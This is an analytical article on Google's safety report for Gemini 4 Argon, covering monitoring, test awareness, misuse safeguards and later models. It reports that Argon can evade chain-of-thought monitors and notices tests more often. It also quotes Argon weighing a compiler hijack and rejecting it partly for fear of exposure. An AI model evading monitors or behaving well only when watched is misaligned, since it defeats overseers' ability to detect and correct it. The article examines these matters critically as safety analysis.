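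Google added two assessments for Argon. One covers the model's propensities, including cheating and exceeding its instructions. The other considers the risk of losing control of Google's models as a whole. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes eleven pages to this second assessment, including three on its key assumptions. This may partly answer the criticisms that Barrett and colleagues made of Google's earlier argument. Reviewers can now challenge specific assumptions, though listing them doesn't show that they are true.

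Google's main defence is monitoring. One set of monitors reads the model's chain of thought and another checks its actions. Both can call in a dedicated response team, and Help Net Security reports that the monitors stop the model's work when needed. Google considers chain-of-thought monitoring one of its most effective techniques. To keep the chain of thought informative, Google avoids training the model directly against the monitors or using their outputs as a training signal.

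However, thezvi concludes from the report that Argon can often defeat this monitoring when it has a reason to, though it then performs worse on hard tasks. This drop in performance could strongly protect against complicated plans. Suppose a plan has three difficult steps, and the model has an 80 per cent chance of completing each if it reasons openly. It would complete all three 51 per cent of the time. If hiding its reasoning halved its chance at each step, it would succeed only 6 per cent of the time, and the failures might expose it.

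This protection would be much less effective against simple sabotage, because a model may need little or no written reasoning to make one harmful change like the faulty CrowdStrike update.

Version 3.0 of the framework had a level for models that might be dangerous even when their reasoning was monitored, but Google removed it in version 3.1, six months before the Argon report. So no level specifically covers Argon's ability to evade monitoring, although Google can still consider it when assessing the TCL and the overall risk. Argon might not have reached the old level, since a model can defeat a monitor in a test without having the means to do severe harm.

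thezvi expects monitoring to become harder even if every laboratory avoids training against it. Models are getting better at tasks without writing down their reasoning, and other parts of training may indirectly encourage them to make the reasoning look acceptable.

### Behaviour in tests

Argon is also much more aware of being tested than its predecessors, according to thezvi, who found mixed evidence on how much this affected the results.

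Suppose a model recognises 60 per cent of tests and always behaves well in them, but misbehaves 2 per cent of the time when it doesn't suspect a test. Evaluators would measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.8 per cent, less than half the rate in ordinary use.

One line of Argon's reasoning shows the difficulty. The model considered hijacking a compiler, a program that turns source code into software, and decided against it because it would become "a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". That was the right decision, but the stated reason depends on an audience. The line doesn't show whether the model would have made the same choice if it believed that no researcher would ever read the transcript. The model may also have had other reasons that it didn't write down.

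Evidence from ordinary work is useful because a model is less likely to identify it as a test. Google already monitors its models while employees use them for coding, so it can compare how often they misbehave there and in its evaluations. A much higher rate in real work would suggest that test awareness had distorted the evaluation results. If the rates were similar, Google could trust its evaluations more, provided the monitors detect misbehaviour equally well in both settings.

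### How much AI research Argon automates

Google inferred from RE-Bench that earlier models did not greatly accelerate AI progress. For Argon, it added an assessment of how far AI has automated machine learning research inside Google DeepMind. That assessment is closer to the evidence that was missing for Gemini 3 Pro.

Google reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and says some components of the work "are getting automated, but humans remain involved". Both can be true because researchers may finish their code sooner and still have to wait for experiments or for a decision on what to try next.

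Google's examples of Argon's engineering fit the second finding. According to Help Net Security, agents based on the model are rewriting more than 800,000 lines of code for the core of Fuchsia, one of Google's operating systems, in Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors. The new code still has to pass audits, tests and review before Google uses it. Agents also replaced 32,000 lines of a video decoder, which then ran 2.7 times as fast as an earlier Rust version with identical output. In both projects, someone had already decided what the software should do, and identical output is easy to check, whereas researchers often don't know in advance what a correct result would look like.

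The first finding is direct evidence about the acceleration CCL, if Google can reliably measure the pace of its research. The second is weaker evidence about the automation CCL, which concerns whether a model can do all of a team's work. People may stay involved because the model needs them, or because Google is cautious or hasn't reorganised its teams yet.

Two weeks after the wider release, Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, said that the company's researchers and models were "working hand in hand to advance capabilities faster", quoted in Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier*. His statement is consistent with the report, since "faster" could mean a small gain and he was promoting a new model. It would be easier to interpret if Google published how much faster.

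### Safeguards against misuse

Google uses several layers of protection, so a harmful request that gets past one may still fail at another. It filters the training data and trains the model to behave safely. While the model answers, other systems check the exchange for signs of misuse. Some are language models instructed to classify text, some look for known patterns, and some examine the model's internal activity. After release, Google looks for intentional misuse across many conversations and can act against accounts. thezvi wanted more detail but accepted that Google keeps many of the specifics vague to protect trade secrets.

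Google emphasised offline monitoring for Deep Think in 2025. Checking answers as the model generates them works better for biological information, because one accurate reply may be enough to do damage. But it can also block legitimate work by scientists and security researchers.

Google tested the safeguards for coverage and resistance to attack. Its resistance tests consider how severe a jailbreak is, which is sensible because a trick that obtains one vague answer is much less dangerous than one that works on every question. Internal and external red teams attacked the safeguards before the wider release. Google wrote in the model card that its red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds", which did not reassure thezvi. Outsiders can learn little from a pass unless they know how demanding the threshold was.

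The clearest published figure is for a different danger, indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in a web page or email that the model reads. On a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, such attacks succeeded 0.7 per cent of the time against Argon. This is good protection for users, but the benchmark does not measure whether users themselves can get dangerous help from the model.

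### The Fairwind Program

Trusted defenders receive Argon through the Fairwind Program, and Google planned to give them and its own teams a version without cyber guardrails. Defenders need this version because a model that refuses to examine an exploit can't help them defend against it. Access also gives them time to fix flaws before attackers get a similar model.

For these users, Google's protection depends on choosing partners carefully and on the partners keeping their access secure. By late October, Fairwind had 650 partners, including Accenture, CrowdStrike and Snowflake, according to Hindustan Times. If each had a 0.1 per cent chance per year of letting the wrong people gain access, the chance of this happening at least once in a given year would be about 48 per cent. The true risk may be much lower, because some partners may not have the unguarded version and Google can cut off an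 account it finds suspicious. But a large programme needs very reliable partners. A model that can act on outside systems could also cause damage by accident, as in the contractor's test of May 2026.

Before the wider release, Google said it was also taking part in the US government's voluntary process for pre-release access to models. This partly addresses the 2025 complaint that Britain's AI Security Institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the public did. The Indian Express thought Google also had a political reason, which was to avoid a dispute with the US government like the one caused by Anthropic's release of its Mythos models. That dispute ended with the Pentagon excluding Anthropic from military contracts.

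### Praise and complaints

thezvi welcomed the length of the report with the words "This is The Way", after criticising Google's short card for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February. He concluded that Argon was a substantial advance for Google but not dangerous enough to "raise the big red flags". Google explained that it had expanded its reporting because capabilities were advancing quickly and the risks called for more transparency.

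Despite the report's length, thezvi found it frustrating because it "often focused on the wrong details" and contained many scores whose meaning he could not determine. The page counts partly support the first complaint. Google spends only about two pages on the cyber CCL, which it could not rule out for Argon, and about eleven on testing the model against the manipulation CCL, which it could rule out. Google may have a good reason to publish less about cyberattacks, since details could help an attacker, but readers still get the least explanation in one of the domains where they have most reason to want it.

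He also accused Google of switching between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the comparison so that Argon always looked better. If 3.1 Pro scored 80 on some measure, 3.8 Flash 90 and Argon 85, Google could show a five-point improvement by choosing 3.1 Pro or a five-point decline by choosing 3.8 Flash. His clearest example was sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The complaint makes the report's reassuring results less reliable. It doesn't undermine the finding about the three levels, because it mostly concerns everyday safety and Google had no obvious interest in making Argon look more dangerous. Google could have avoided the problem by using the same earlier models in every comparison.

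thezvi was more worried about the growing use of "holistic" assessments, in which a company runs many tests and then makes an overall judgement. He thought that this works in a company with a strong safety culture and fails completely in one that only wants to appear safe. The practical decisions of the three leading laboratories had seemed reasonable to him so far, but none of them would commit to anything firm.

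### Carbon and Neon

Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October, about two weeks after Argon's wider release. It called the model a "significant leap" for cyber defence, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Carbon*, and again limited access at first to selected defenders. Neon, a faster and cheaper model, followed in mid-November. It replaced Argon and was the fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. Google had also released Hydrogen, a model for quick everyday tasks, in that period.

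The table shows the published results on cybersecurity and prompt injection.

| Test | Argon | Carbon | Neon |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench Pro (finding flaws) | Not stated | 88.2% | 90.5% |
| ExploitGym (exploiting flaws) | Not stated | 54.8% | Not stated |
| CWE-bench (repairing flaws) | 68% | 71.0% | 70.7%, on a newer version |
| Successful prompt injections, Gray Swan | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |

Carbon's result on ExploitGym is the most relevant to the cyber CCL, because attackers need to exploit flaws rather than repair them. Google ran the three cyber tests on Carbon without guardrails, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors*. Google also says the model can work for days on complex engineering tasks and recover from dead ends. Gemini 3 Pro still struggled with at least some long, connected work of this kind.

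These improvements seem large enough to call for a new full assessment under version 3.1 of the framework. It is unclear whether Google published framework results for Carbon. An edition of Google DeepMind's model card index whose latest entry is dated 5 November lists no card for Carbon. Argon's card has the same date as Argon's wider release, so Google may have planned to publish Carbon's at the same stage. Articles on Carbon in Help Net Security, The Indian Express and Hindustan Times describe its safeguards and benchmark scores but include no finding on any CCL or TCL.

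Google reported that, during coding work with its teams, Carbon triggered almost 80 per cent fewer alerts than Argon for serious behaviour that conflicted with the model's instructions. This is encouraging, and more persuasive than a good score on a test the model could easily recognise, because Carbon was doing real work. But Google did not publish the number of alerts, so the remaining risk could be tiny or substantial.

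Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* reports even fewer such alerts for Neon than for Carbon, and a 0.09 per cent rate of misaligned actions in tests. Google gave Neon safeguards comparable to Carbon's against cyber and biological misuse, but made it refuse legitimate work less often. Neon refused 1.98 per cent of tasks on one coding benchmark and none on a related science benchmark.

A lower price can matter as much for misuse as a higher score. Google says that Neon's result on SEC-bench Pro cost roughly half as much per challenge as those of competing models, so an attacker who got around the safeguards could afford about twice as many attempts. In its announcement, Google does not say whether Neon is approaching any CCL, but refers readers to a separate model card. The 217-page report describes Argon, which Google replaced five weeks after Argon's wider release, so it does not cover the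 model used by developers who moved to Neon in November.
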